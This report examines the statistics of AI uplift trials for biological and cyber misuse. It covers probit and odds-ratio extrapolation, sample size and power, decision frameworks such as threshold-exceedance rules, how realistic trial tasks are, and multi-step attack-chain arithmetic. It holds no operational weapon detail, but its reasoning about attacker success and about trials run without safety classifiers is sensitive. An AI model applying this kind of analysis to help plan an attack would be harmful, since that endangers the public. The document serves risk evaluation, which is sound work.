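| Task | Reached milestone, control arm | Reached milestone, AI arm | Shift at milestone | Shift at full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | +0.15 | −0.11 |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | −0.01 | +0.27 |
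| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% | +0.42 | +0.25 |

For cell culture, the two shifts are similar. For cloning, AI users were ahead at the milestone and behind at the final endpoint. The virus task is a special case because its milestone and final endpoint relied on different measurements, and more people in the AI arm achieved full success (14) than reached the milestone (10). Small numbers could explain all of these differences. Still, a modeller could report a shift of −0.01 or +0.27 for virus production depending on the endpoint, so it is better to choose the endpoint before seeing the results.

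### Applying the effect to a rarer outcome

Trials need tasks that a fair number of people can complete, but a real attack may have a much lower chance of success. A modeller using the trial's result for cell culture must therefore decide what stays the same when the baseline falls from 55% to, say, 1%. The table shows five possibilities, each of which reproduces the trial's result exactly at the original baseline.

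| What stays the same | Value in cell culture | Success with AI if baseline is 1% | Success with AI if baseline is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio for success | 1.25 | 1.25% | 0.12% |
| Odds ratio | 1.79 | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| Probit shift | 0.36 | 2.5% | 0.32% |
| Difference in success rates | 13.6 points | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Risk ratio for failure | 0.70 | 31% | 30% |

Even the first three rows give very different predictions. In 1,000 attempts with a 1% baseline, AI would add between two and three successes if the risk ratio stayed constant, about eight if the odds ratio did, and about 15 if the probit shift did. The relative gap widens as the baseline falls. At 0.1%, a constant probit shift more than triples the chance of success, while a constant risk ratio raises it by only a quarter.

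The last row follows from Abbott's formula. If AI rescues 30% of the people who would otherwise fail, the failure rate falls to 70% of its original value, whatever the baseline. The cell culture result comes from a single baseline, so it can't rule out that the same advice would also rescue 30% of the people who would otherwise fail a task with a 99% unaided failure rate, though this seems implausible.

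RNA quantification, one of the trial's harder tasks, provides a rough check. Its baseline success rate was 6.6%, and 10.4% of the AI arm succeeded. Applying the effect from cell culture to that baseline predicts 8.2% by risk ratio, 11.2% by odds ratio and 12.5% by probit shift. It predicts 20% by the difference in success rates and 35% by the risk ratio for failure, and these two methods look wrong, at least if AI is about equally useful for both tasks. The first three methods predict roughly six, nine and ten successes in the AI arm of 77, and there were eight. These predictions are too close together for the trial to show which of the three methods is best, although the methods give very different answers for rare outcomes.

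A better test would give the same AI help to people attempting easy, medium and hard versions of one task. If the probit shift stayed the same while the risk ratio changed, the probit scale would be the better choice for that kind of task. The hard version would need many participants because few of them would succeed.

### The shape of the curve

Choosing between the odds ratio and the probit shift means choosing between a logistic curve and a probit curve. A given increase in dose always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on a logistic curve, and always adds the same amount to the probit on a probit curve. The two curves are nearly identical in the middle but differ when the probability of success is close to 0 or 1.

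The table compares a probit curve with a logistic curve that matches it at 50% and 84%. One unit of dose equals one standard deviation of tolerance on the probit curve.

| Dose | Probit curve | Logistic curve | Logistic divided by probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit above the median | 84% | 84% | 1 |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 unit below | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| 2 units below | 2.3% | 3.4% | 1.5 |
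| 3 units below | 0.13% | 0.67% | 4.9 |
| 4 units below | 0.003% | 0.13% | 40 |

The logistic curve gives higher probabilities than the probit curve far below the median, yet the odds ratio predicted a smaller effect than the probit shift when the baseline was 1%. Both happen because the probit curve is steeper at the low end. Its probability drops faster as the dose falls and, from the same low baseline, rises faster as the dose increases, at least in proportion.

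An ordinary trial could not tell these curves apart where they differ most. Three units below the median, 1,000 participants would produce about one success if the probit curve were correct and about seven if the logistic were. At four units below, 100,000 participants would produce about three successes on the probit curve and about 126 on the logistic.

Measuring the baseline directly can remove part of this uncertainty. If a modeller knows that 0.1% of unaided attempts succeed, the choice of curve affects only the estimate of how much AI raises that rate. For the shift seen in cell culture, the two curves would give 0.18% and 0.32%, less than a twofold difference. A modeller who infers the baseline by extending a curve from tasks that half of participants can complete could be wrong by a factor of 40 before adding any effect of AI.

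## How much uncertainty do small samples leave?

Even the Active Site trial, the largest laboratory trial so far, had fewer than 80 people in each arm, so chance alone could have produced most of the probit shifts it found. The results are consistent with dose-response curves that rise steeply, barely rise or, for some endpoints, fall.

### Margins of error on the probit scale

The approximate standard error of a probit value is

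SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) / φ(z)

p is the share of people in an arm who succeeded, n is the number of people in that arm, and z is the probit value of p. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The numerator is the standard error of a proportion, and dividing by φ(z) converts it to the probit scale.

For the core sequence, the standard errors are 0.222 for the control arm and 0.238 for the AI arm. The standard error of the shift is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.325. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

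| Endpoint | Probit shift | Standard error | 95% interval | Success with AI that the interval allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | −0.12 | 0.325 | −0.76 to 0.52 | 1% to 16%, from a baseline of 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 0.36 | 0.208 | −0.05 to 0.77 | 53% to 82%, from a baseline of 55% |

For the core sequence, the data are consistent with a curve on which AI greatly lowers the success rate, leaves it unchanged, or more than doubles it. For cell culture, they are consistent with anything from a very slight fall to a steep rise.

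The formula is only a rough guide when an arm has four or five successes. Hong and colleagues used another method to calculate an interval for the risk ratio, which implies a success rate with AI of between 1.6% and 17%, close to the formula's range. Both ranges treat the baseline as exactly 6.6%, but five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true baseline of anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

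The uncertainty grows when a modeller extends the curve beyond the tested dose. The cell culture curve predicts 80% success at a dose of 2, with an interval of 58% to 93% from sampling error alone, even if the probit curve has exactly the right shape.

### Why rare success is the worst case

The next table applies the formula to an arm of 77 people at different true success rates. The last column shows how many people an arm would need at each rate to match the precision of 77 people at a success rate of 50%.

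| True success rate | Expected successes among 77 | Standard error of probit value | People needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.5 | 0.14 | 77 |
| 20% | 15.4 | 0.16 | 100 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 0.24 | 220 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.43 | 680 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 1.07 | 4,300 |

When success is rare, one or two people can change the result substantially. Two more successes in the AI arm would have changed the shift for the core sequence from −0.12 to +0.09. In cell culture, two more successes would have raised the shift by only 0.07.

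The last two rows of the table are optimistic because, at a true success rate of 1%, an arm of 77 people would have no successes 46% of the time, and a success rate of zero has no finite probit value. Yet such low success rates are probably the range that matters most for misuse.

### What the trial expected to find

Hong and colleagues expected more successes than their trial produced. Based on pilot simulations, they predicted that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference (90% power).

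The control arm's success rate at cell culture was close to what was expected (55% observed, 53% expected), but its success rates were much lower than expected at cloning (18% observed, 58.5% expected) and virus production (12% observed, 42% expected). Because the primary endpoint required success at all three tasks, these overestimates compounded.

Other people were also too optimistic. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median forecasts and the probit shift that each pair implies.

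| | Control arm | AI arm | Probit shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 0.64 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 0.56 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 0.41 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 0.27 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −0.12 |

The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but they implied the smallest effect of AI. Their implied shift of 0.27 is well within the trial's interval, while the shifts implied by the trial plan and by all forecasters together are slightly above its upper end of 0.52. The comparison is rough because each forecast is a median and there were only 17 virologists.

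The trial found a baseline success rate of 6.6%. Hong and colleagues estimate that, at this baseline, the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would raise success to about 12%, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to about 17%. So if AI had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would probably have missed it.

### How many people a trial would need

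For 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the control arm and the AI arm. Suppose AI doubles the success rate.

| Baseline | With AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
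| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

In the last three rows, the control arm would average between 21 and 24 successes. The number of successes matters more than the number of participants, and Active Site's control arm had five.

A one-sided test, which Hong and colleagues used, needs about a fifth fewer people because it tests only for a benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which would raise the second and third figures to about 540 and 3,900.

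Repeating the trial at its original size might well produce another inconclusive result. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters who, after learning the outcome, predicted that 7% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If the baseline stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 640 people per arm to detect a rise to 11% with 80% power. But the forecasters may be underestimating newer models, given the improvement in advice on cloning.

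### "No significant difference" and "no effect"

If a result is not statistically significant, chance could plausibly explain the difference between the arms. The true difference is not necessarily zero, or even small, as the wide interval for the core sequence shows.

To show that AI has no important effect, researchers would have to decide how large an effect would be important, then run a trial precise enough to rule it out. Suppose they considered any probit shift between −0.2 and 0.2 unimportant. From a baseline of 6.6%, that range corresponds to success rates with AI of between 4.4% and 9.5%. Even if the observed shift were exactly zero, each arm would need about 720 people for the interval to fit inside this range.

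The same caution applies when nobody succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes among 77 people is (1 − p)⁷⁷. This is 5% when p is 3.8%, so an arm with no successes could still come from a population in which nearly one person in 26 would succeed. When none of n people succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n, so researchers would need about 3,000 people with no successes to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

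None of the plans in Anthropic's 2026 study of 33 people were fully viable, but even if all 33 had used AI, the true rate of fully viable plans could still be almost 9%.

### Getting more from the same people

Pooling several tasks in one model is the easiest way to narrow the intervals. For the core sequence, Hong and colleagues' pooled model gives a risk ratio interval of 0.69 to 2.35, about half as wide on a logarithmic scale as the raw interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Without pooling, narrowing the interval that much would take roughly four times as many participants. Under the model, there is a 78% probability that AI helps with the core sequence and a 22% probability that it makes no difference or hinders.

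The model is hierarchical, so it pulls each task's estimate towards a shared average, most strongly where the data are weakest. This makes sense if AI helps to a similar degree on each task. But if AI makes people worse at cloning, pooling will hide some of that effect, because better results from cell culture will raise the cloning estimate. Five tasks are also too few to show clearly how much the effects vary, so the result depends partly on how much variation the modeller considered plausible beforehand.

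Pooling is also limited because the 765 task results come from only 153 people, who each attempted all five tasks. The simple common slope of 0.19 for the five tasks would have an interval of −0.02 to 0.40 if the results were independent. If success at any two tasks had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen to about −0.12 to 0.50. The skill term in Hong and colleagues' model accounts for correlation between the same person's results.

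Finer measures of progress also help because they use differences that a pass-or-fail endpoint ignores. About 80% of each arm eventually passed the micropipetting task, and the difference in success rates was well within the range of chance (P = 0.33). But the median time to success was 2.0 days in the AI arm and 3.1 days in the control arm, and a test comparing the timing of successes gave P = 0.016. For cell culture, the same test gave P = 0.012, compared with P = 0.059 for the difference in success rates.

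These gains in sensitivity come with some risk, because examining several measures makes a chance finding more likely. Another analysis of the micropipetting times, which compared average time over the whole trial, found no clear difference (P = 0.36). A modeller would still have to work out how much the probability of finishing a harder task rises with faster progress.

### Why significant results from small trials are often too large

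In a small trial, an observed effect must be large to be statistically significant. With five successes in the control arm, Active Site's AI arm would have needed at least 13 successes to pass the trial's significance test, a risk ratio of about 2.6. If the true risk ratio were 1.5, any significant result with five control successes would overstate it by at least 70%.

The exaggeration can be worse on the probit scale. Suppose the true shift for the core sequence is 0.2. A trial of this size would find a significant benefit only about 15% of the time, and those significant estimates would average about 0.7. A curve built only from significant results would therefore be much too steep, so the analysis should also include inconclusive trials, with their full margins of error.

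### Turning a small trial into a decision

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model even when the evidence is uncertain. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) propose a decision rule and apply it to an unreleased model. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the researchers were at Amazon and the others at Nemesys Insights.

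In the study, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans, and experts scored them without knowing who had used AI. Each type of weapon had three groups of 35 to 49 people. One group used AI from the start, another worked without it, and the third wrote plans without AI on the first day and used AI to revise them on the second.

The framework makes two comparisons. The first is between plans written with AI and the first-day plans written without it. The second is between the third group's plans before and after revision. AI provides "material uplift" if at least one measure of plan quality meets two conditions in both comparisons:

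- the improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons
- the improvement is at least 10% of the measure's range, such as 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

Only the radiological plans met this standard. The chemical plans improved on some operational measures when people revised them with AI, but did not meet the standard in both comparisons.

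The rule's minimum effect size keeps a trivial effect from counting just because a study is large, and its correction reduces false alarms from testing many measures. The rule also gives developers less freedom to explain away an unwelcome result.

However, it can easily miss real effects. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study compares 45 people with AI to 90 without it, and the correction covers 30 comparisons. An observed improvement would have to be at least about 11.5 points to be significant. If the true improvement were 10 points, the study would detect it on a given measure only about a third of the time, and the improvement would still have to pass the second comparison. When the study did detect it, its estimates would average about 14 points.

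A smaller study would miss even more, so a developer could make a model more likely to pass by testing fewer people. The framework counts a result below the threshold as no material uplift, whether the study showed that the effect was small or was too imprecise to tell.

A fairer rule would have a third verdict, "inconclusive". The developer could conclude that uplift was below the threshold only if the whole interval lay below it. Drug trials already have a similar option. *BOP2-DC* (2021) combines statistical and clinical criteria and allows a "consider" verdict between "go" and "no-go". *Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)* (2026), a method for early cancer trials, uses simulations to set its thresholds based on the consequences of acting on weak evidence and of failing to act on good evidence. Gupta and colleagues instead chose some of their cut-offs in discussion with experts.

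The second comparison also has a problem that more participants would not solve. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without AI, so any improvement could have come partly from four more hours of work.

The framework has another test of reliability, which compares AI-assisted plans with past plots. For radiological weapons, experts gave AI-assisted plans an average 23% chance of delivering the weapon, above the threshold of 7%. But that threshold comes from three successes in 42 known plots, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. The test also covers only plans made with AI, so it cannot show how much AI contributed.

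After the study, the developers added safeguards against radiological misuse, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a second test. The safeguards may well have worked, but a second test would often give a lower result even if nothing had changed, because results that cross a threshold tend to be partly due to chance.

### What larger trials would cost

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 320 people per arm would cost about $8 million, and one with 2,300 per arm about $57 million. These estimates are probably too high because most of the trial's costs were fixed, according to METR's post on the trial. But each extra participant still needs laboratory space, materials and pay for up to 156 hours of work.

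The post argues that money is less of an obstacle than staff, especially people who can organise such a large trial. It compares the trial's cost with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. AI companies could fund trials jointly, or government AI safety institutes could run them. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts would be harder still, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

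Researchers could also pool several smaller trials into one large sample. METR's post proposes running a trial every six months. At that pace, reaching 320 people per arm would take about four trials of Active Site's size, or roughly two years. Reaching 2,300 per arm would take about 30 trials and 15 years. The AI models would change many times in that time, so the pooled sample would no longer measure the effect of a single dose.

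Trials would need fewer participants if they used tasks that more people can complete. Detecting a probit shift of 0.36 with 80% power would take about 1,240 people per arm at a baseline of 1%, but only about 200 at the cell culture baseline of 55%. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the baseline before a trial begins, or longer trials that give participants more time to succeed.

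## How far are trial tasks from real attacks?

Trials leave out parts of a real attack, recruit people who are not attackers and restrict what those people may do. These differences can bias the success rates, which set the dose-response curve's height, and the estimated uplift, which sets its slope. The two biases can go in different directions. For example, giving participants a free laboratory makes success easier with or without AI, but it could make AI look either more or less useful than it would be to an attacker.

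| Difference from a real attack | Success rates in the trial | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and materials provided | Too high | Depends on how much AI helps people obtain them |
| Steps tested separately | Too high for a whole attack | Unknown |
| No active defenders | Too high | Unknown, since AI helps defenders too |
| Participants less persistent than attackers | Probably too low | Unknown |
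| No help from other people | Too low | Probably too high, if helpers could replace AI |
| Safeguards on, but attackers can avoid them | Too low in the AI arm | Too low |
| Safeguards off, but attackers cannot avoid them | Too high in the AI arm | Too high |
| Attackers use newer models | Probably too low in the AI arm | Probably too low |

### Tasks

Hong and colleagues did not test whether participants could acquire materials or set up a laboratory. They split the work into separate tasks. Because they supplied the DNA for virus production, participants could succeed at that task without completing cloning. Even those who succeeded at all three core tasks never had to use their own product from one task in the next, where a small defect might have caused a failure. The cloning task was also simpler than real cloning. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that participants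 could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project without more expertise or resources.

An attacker working in secret would also lack ordinary support. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a normal laboratory can call a technician when equipment breaks, but a secret one would risk being exposed if it did. Active Site's participants, by contrast, had a fully equipped laboratory and a service that checked their DNA within 24 hours.

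Because of these omissions, the trial's success rates are higher than they would be for a complete attack. How the omissions affect uplift depends on how useful AI is for the missing parts. Olvera thinks AI helps substantially with sourcing materials but much less with the physical work. If so, the trial left out a part where AI is especially useful, and its estimate of uplift would be too low.

The targets in the RAND trial were passive, whereas real defenders can notice an intruder and respond. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may also be strengthening defenders, which a test of attackers alone cannot measure. Against active defenders, an attacker's chance of success would depend on both sides' doses of AI help. A curve based on passive targets would overstate that chance, and would also overstate how much better AI helps attackers if defenders gained as much from it.

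The people who run trials also worry about realism. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers, one of whom was working on a cybersecurity study and asked "who cares about the uplift that's given" if the tasks are unrealistic. Another pointed out that a study has to restrict participants to a few routes, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

This restriction could cause a trial to miss a large effect. Suppose an attacker has three routes, each with a 2% chance of success, and AI raises that chance to 10% for only one of them. A trial that tested one route, chosen at random, would miss the effect two times out of three, even with unlimited participants. But an attacker who could tell which route AI had made easier would be five times as likely to succeed as without AI. One interviewee suggested asking experts, before a trial begins, how well its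 task represents the real one and what each result would imply.

### People

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals or other volunteers, whose motives and limits differ from an attacker's. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study protocol. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good performance, so they had little reason to cheat or to persist with a difficult question.

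A determined attacker might keep trying for much longer than trial participants do, so success rates in trials may be too low. But Active Site's participants were fairly committed, attending 37 of 39 sessions on average. They may also have been more capable than many would-be attackers.

Persistent people could gain more or less from AI than a trial suggests. They would gain less if AI's main benefit was motivation, which Aguirre and colleagues think was part of the help that novices received. They could gain more if using AI well takes months of practice.

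Active Site's participants worked alone and could not study the tasks at home. They could read online forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. A real attacker could ask for advice or recruit someone with a skill they lacked. Such help would raise the success rate with or without AI, and would probably reduce uplift if people could give the same advice as a model.

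Time limits could also bias the results in either direction. If AI mostly makes people faster, a short trial will overstate its benefit, because the control arm would catch up later. If AI helps people start a difficult task that takes months, a short trial will miss some of its benefit.

Participants' skill at using AI matters too. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably gain little from it, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Despite their training, 40% of participants in Active Site's AI arm never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that prior experience with language models changed AI's effect on cell culture (P = 0.12), but the trial was too small to rule out such an effect.

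Another interviewee said that people often fail to distinguish how well users perform with AI now from how well they would perform a few years after a model's release. A trial measures the first, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to estimate the second.

### Conditions

Active Site's models had no safety classifiers, while half of the AI users in the RAND trial encountered refusals. Neither condition represents every attacker, because only some can avoid safeguards. Hong and colleagues caution against using the Active Site results to estimate worst-case risk, even though the models had no classifiers, since an attacker might have specialized biology models or software that automates laboratory work.

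The right control arm depends on the purpose of the trial. An arm with no AI suits the start of a dose-response curve, and both large biology trials blocked even the AI summaries in search results. But people outside a trial already have some AI, so a comparison with no AI does not show how much a new model would add to what attackers can already use.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor creates a different problem, because small increases can go undetected and add up to a large one. One interviewee likened this to a frog in slowly heating water. Suppose that 2% of people succeed without AI, and that each of five successive models adds 0.2 to the probit value. The success rate rises to 3.2%, 4.9%, 7.3%, 10.5% and then 14.6%. A trial of ordinary size would probably miss each increase, since none is more than about four percentage points, but together the five models make success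 about seven times as likely.

Control participants can also break the rules by secretly using AI. In a drug trial, they usually cannot get the drug, but almost anyone can open a chatbot. Secret use would normally make the arms more alike and understate uplift. Interviewees suggested monitoring the control arm or offering an amnesty after the study so that participants could admit to using AI.

There is also no placebo for a chatbot, so participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. This makes it harder to measure what the model itself contributes, but it matters less for predicting how attackers would perform, since attackers also know when they are using AI.

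A modeller can adjust for these differences only if researchers report them. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week. Three of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed were not expected to be published, because of commercial or security concerns.

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues are good evidence of the problems researchers encounter, but they do not show how much each problem changes trial results. The research team approached 53 people, of whom 16 took part, and only one of those worked at an AI company. Two members of the team also worked on the Active Site trial.

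### A chain of steps

An attack can require success at several steps. Suppose there are five independent steps and a person without AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. A 1.4-fold gain at each step therefore produces a 5.4-fold gain overall, so reporting only the gain for a typical step would greatly understate the effect on the whole attack.

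The result changes if AI helps with only some steps, or if the same people tend to succeed at all of them.

| Assumption | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Probit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, AI helps with all five | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 | 0.90 |
| Independent steps, AI helps with four | 3.1% | 12.0% | 3.8 | 0.69 |
| Independent steps, AI helps with one | 3.1% | 4.4% | 1.4 | 0.15 |
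| Related steps, AI helps with all five | 16.7% | 36.6% | 2.2 | 0.62 |
| The same people succeed at every step | 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.52 |

In the row for related steps, the assumed correlation between a person's abilities at any two steps is 0.5 on the probit scale. In the last row, anyone who can do one step can do them all, so adding steps makes no difference.

The Active Site results suggest that success at one step is related to success at another. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about four people across the two arms would have succeeded at both, but nine did. Differences in skill probably explain part of this, as does counting dropouts as failures. Multiplying the average success rates for separate tasks would therefore understate the chance of completing the sequence and could exaggerate AI's effect on it.

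A single very hard step can keep the overall chance of success low even when AI helps with all the others. If one of the five independent steps has a 1% chance of success that AI does not improve, AI help with the other four raises the overall chance nearly fourfold, but only from 0.06% to 0.24%.

Olvera argues that an unskilled person would almost certainly fail, using a chain of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success. The overall chance is 0.8%, and she expects it to stay extremely low even if a language model helps with some steps. This is reasonable if AI helps with only one or two. But if AI raised the chance of success at all seven steps to 70%, the overall chance would be 8.2%, more than ten times as high. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many steps AI can help with, and whether any step remains close to impossible.

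Trials can help identify the steps that matter most. In the recount by Rodriguez and colleagues, 60 of the 77 people in Active Site's AI arm requested cloning materials. Of those 60, 33 used the right pieces of DNA, 29 of the 33 also used the right method, and 12 of the 29 succeeded. Perfect advice about which pieces to use could have multiplied the number of successes by at most 60/33, or 1.8, if the later success rates had stayed the same. Perfect practical work could have multiplied it by 29/12, or 2.4. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, where a little uplift could lead to many more successful attacks.

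Persistence and teamwork also make success much more likely, with or without AI. If a person can try each of the five steps up to three times, and the tries are independent, the overall chance of success is 51% without AI and 87% with it. If two people try each step once and only one has to succeed, the chances are 24% and 62%. The risk ratio falls from 5.4 to 1.7 in the first case and to 2.6 in the second. A trial of people working alone under a time limit could therefore understate the danger from a persistent team and overstate how much of that danger comes from AI.

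### How many people try

The number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try and how often. Suppose 100 people each make one attempt a year, with a 2% chance of success. On average, two attempts would succeed each year. If AI raises the chance to 3%, three would succeed.

Now suppose that AI also encourages 100 less capable people to try, each with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and lets everyone make two attempts a year. The expected number of successes rises to eight a year, four times the original figure. The average chance of success per attempt is still 2%, so someone who looked only at the success rate would see no change.

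A trial cannot measure whether AI brings in new attackers, because everyone in it has already agreed to attempt the task. The early help novices received in the RAND trial suggests that it could, and Aguirre and colleagues advise AI companies to try to prevent this. But volunteers' success in getting past a first question is only weak evidence of what people would do when the attempt is a crime.

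Few people have both the desire and the skills to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the concern that AI could enlarge this group by giving the skills to people who already have the motive. Olvera replies in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that attackers choose the weapon most likely to achieve their aim. Biological weapons are hard to control, and AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so attackers may still prefer those.

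This is a reason to expect fewer biological attacks than an uplift trial alone might suggest. It is less reassuring about AI misuse in general, since someone who chooses a cyberattack instead may still cause serious damage. It also does not apply to attackers who are drawn to biological weapons because the effects are hard to control.

### Whose uplift matters?

Most of these trials test novices. One objection is that people with some training are more dangerous, because they already have many of the skills and may need help with only one or two steps. They can also ask better questions and recognize wrong answers. If AI models become useful to them before they become useful to novices, developers who wait for novices to succeed in a trial will get the warning too late.

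Past attackers provide some support for this view. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientists with graduate training. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory.

Novices are worth testing because there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 have doctorates in biology, and that one person in a million would attempt a mass killing. That gives about 300 would-be attackers, of whom an average of 0.2 would have a biology doctorate. If trained attackers had a 30% chance of success, untrained ones would cause as many successful attacks once their chance reached 0.02%. No existing trial is nearly large enough to distinguish a 0.02% success rate from zero.

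The calculation assumes that training is unrelated to the wish to attack. It leaves out the damage per attack, which may be greater when an expert succeeds, and the large group of people, such as biology graduates, who are neither novices nor holders of doctorates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns in an essay that Transformer quotes that AI could give intelligence to malicious people of average ability and could also help experts cause greater destruction.

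The evidence on who gains more from AI is mixed. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an in-person hacking contest in which more expert users gave the AI better instructions with more technical detail, while novices' poor instructions led to errors and failures. But the research question was about expertise with AI, so the result may not reflect training in security. In the RAND trial, novices gained more percentage points on the easiest attack chain, though the evidence for a real difference was weak.

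The answer can also depend on the measure. Suppose AI gives everyone the probit shift seen in cell culture, 0.36. A group with a 1% chance of success would rise to 2.5%, and a group with a 30% chance would rise to 43%. Both sides of the dispute could then be right about the same results, because the less skilled group has the larger risk ratio, but AI adds about nine times as many successes per person in the more skilled group.

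A useful curve would need separate data for people with different levels of training. Experts' time is expensive, and one interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues had tested law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Experts also differ greatly from one another, so it may be more efficient to compare each expert's work with and without AI, on tasks of similar difficulty, than to compare two separate groups.

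### Is hands-on skill a lasting barrier?

Many people who doubt that AI will help novices build biological weapons point to tacit knowledge. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that people learn laboratory work by practising with a mentor, and that reading cannot replace this. Another part of the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, is working out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one. The article says that a textbook alone cannot teach this, but that AI models are beginning to help.

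SecureBio, the nonprofit that took part in the reanalysis of the Active Site trial, made the opposite case in October 2026. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a new kind of failure can take years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers weak protection.

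As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 US degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a biological engineering competition each year. But most of these people have teachers, colleagues and legitimate laboratories. The figures show that many people can learn the skills with support, though they are weaker evidence of what someone could do alone and in secret.

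The Active Site trial gives each side some support. More than half of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues say challenges the assumption that novices need a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants had completed the core sequence after eight weeks. That does not refute Jia and colleagues, who estimate that learning to carry out a procedure takes weeks to months. Many of the cloning failures also followed wrong choices of materials, which better advice could prevent.

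The main disagreement is therefore about whether a dangerous outcome requires expert judgement. If it does, the next question is how soon AI could supply it. According to the Hindustan Times article, the latest AI models score between 55% and 61% on the written Virology Capabilities Test, well above the average for individual experts.

AI agents do worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; not the older LAB-Bench) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the relevant knowledge.

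That is some evidence that expert judgement is still a barrier for AI, but the criteria were based on each laboratory's decisions, and other choices might sometimes have been just as good. The result for hints suggests that the gap could close quickly if developers find a way to make models use the information they already contain. Physical skill may remain a barrier for longer, because a person with a better chatbot still has to do the physical work. Laboratory automation could weaken that barrier too, but a trial in which novices do everything by hand would not detect the change.

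## How do risk models use uplift evidence now?

Researchers already estimate the harm from AI misuse without fitting a dose-response curve. Four published approaches connect some measure of AI help to a probability of success or harm, but none uses a success rate from a randomized trial. Their numbers come from experts, AI models imitating experts, tests of AI agents working alone, or the researchers' own assumptions.

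### Benchmark scores and expert estimates

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, built nine models of cyberattacks for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The scenarios range from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a national agency conducting espionage. Each model estimates the expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

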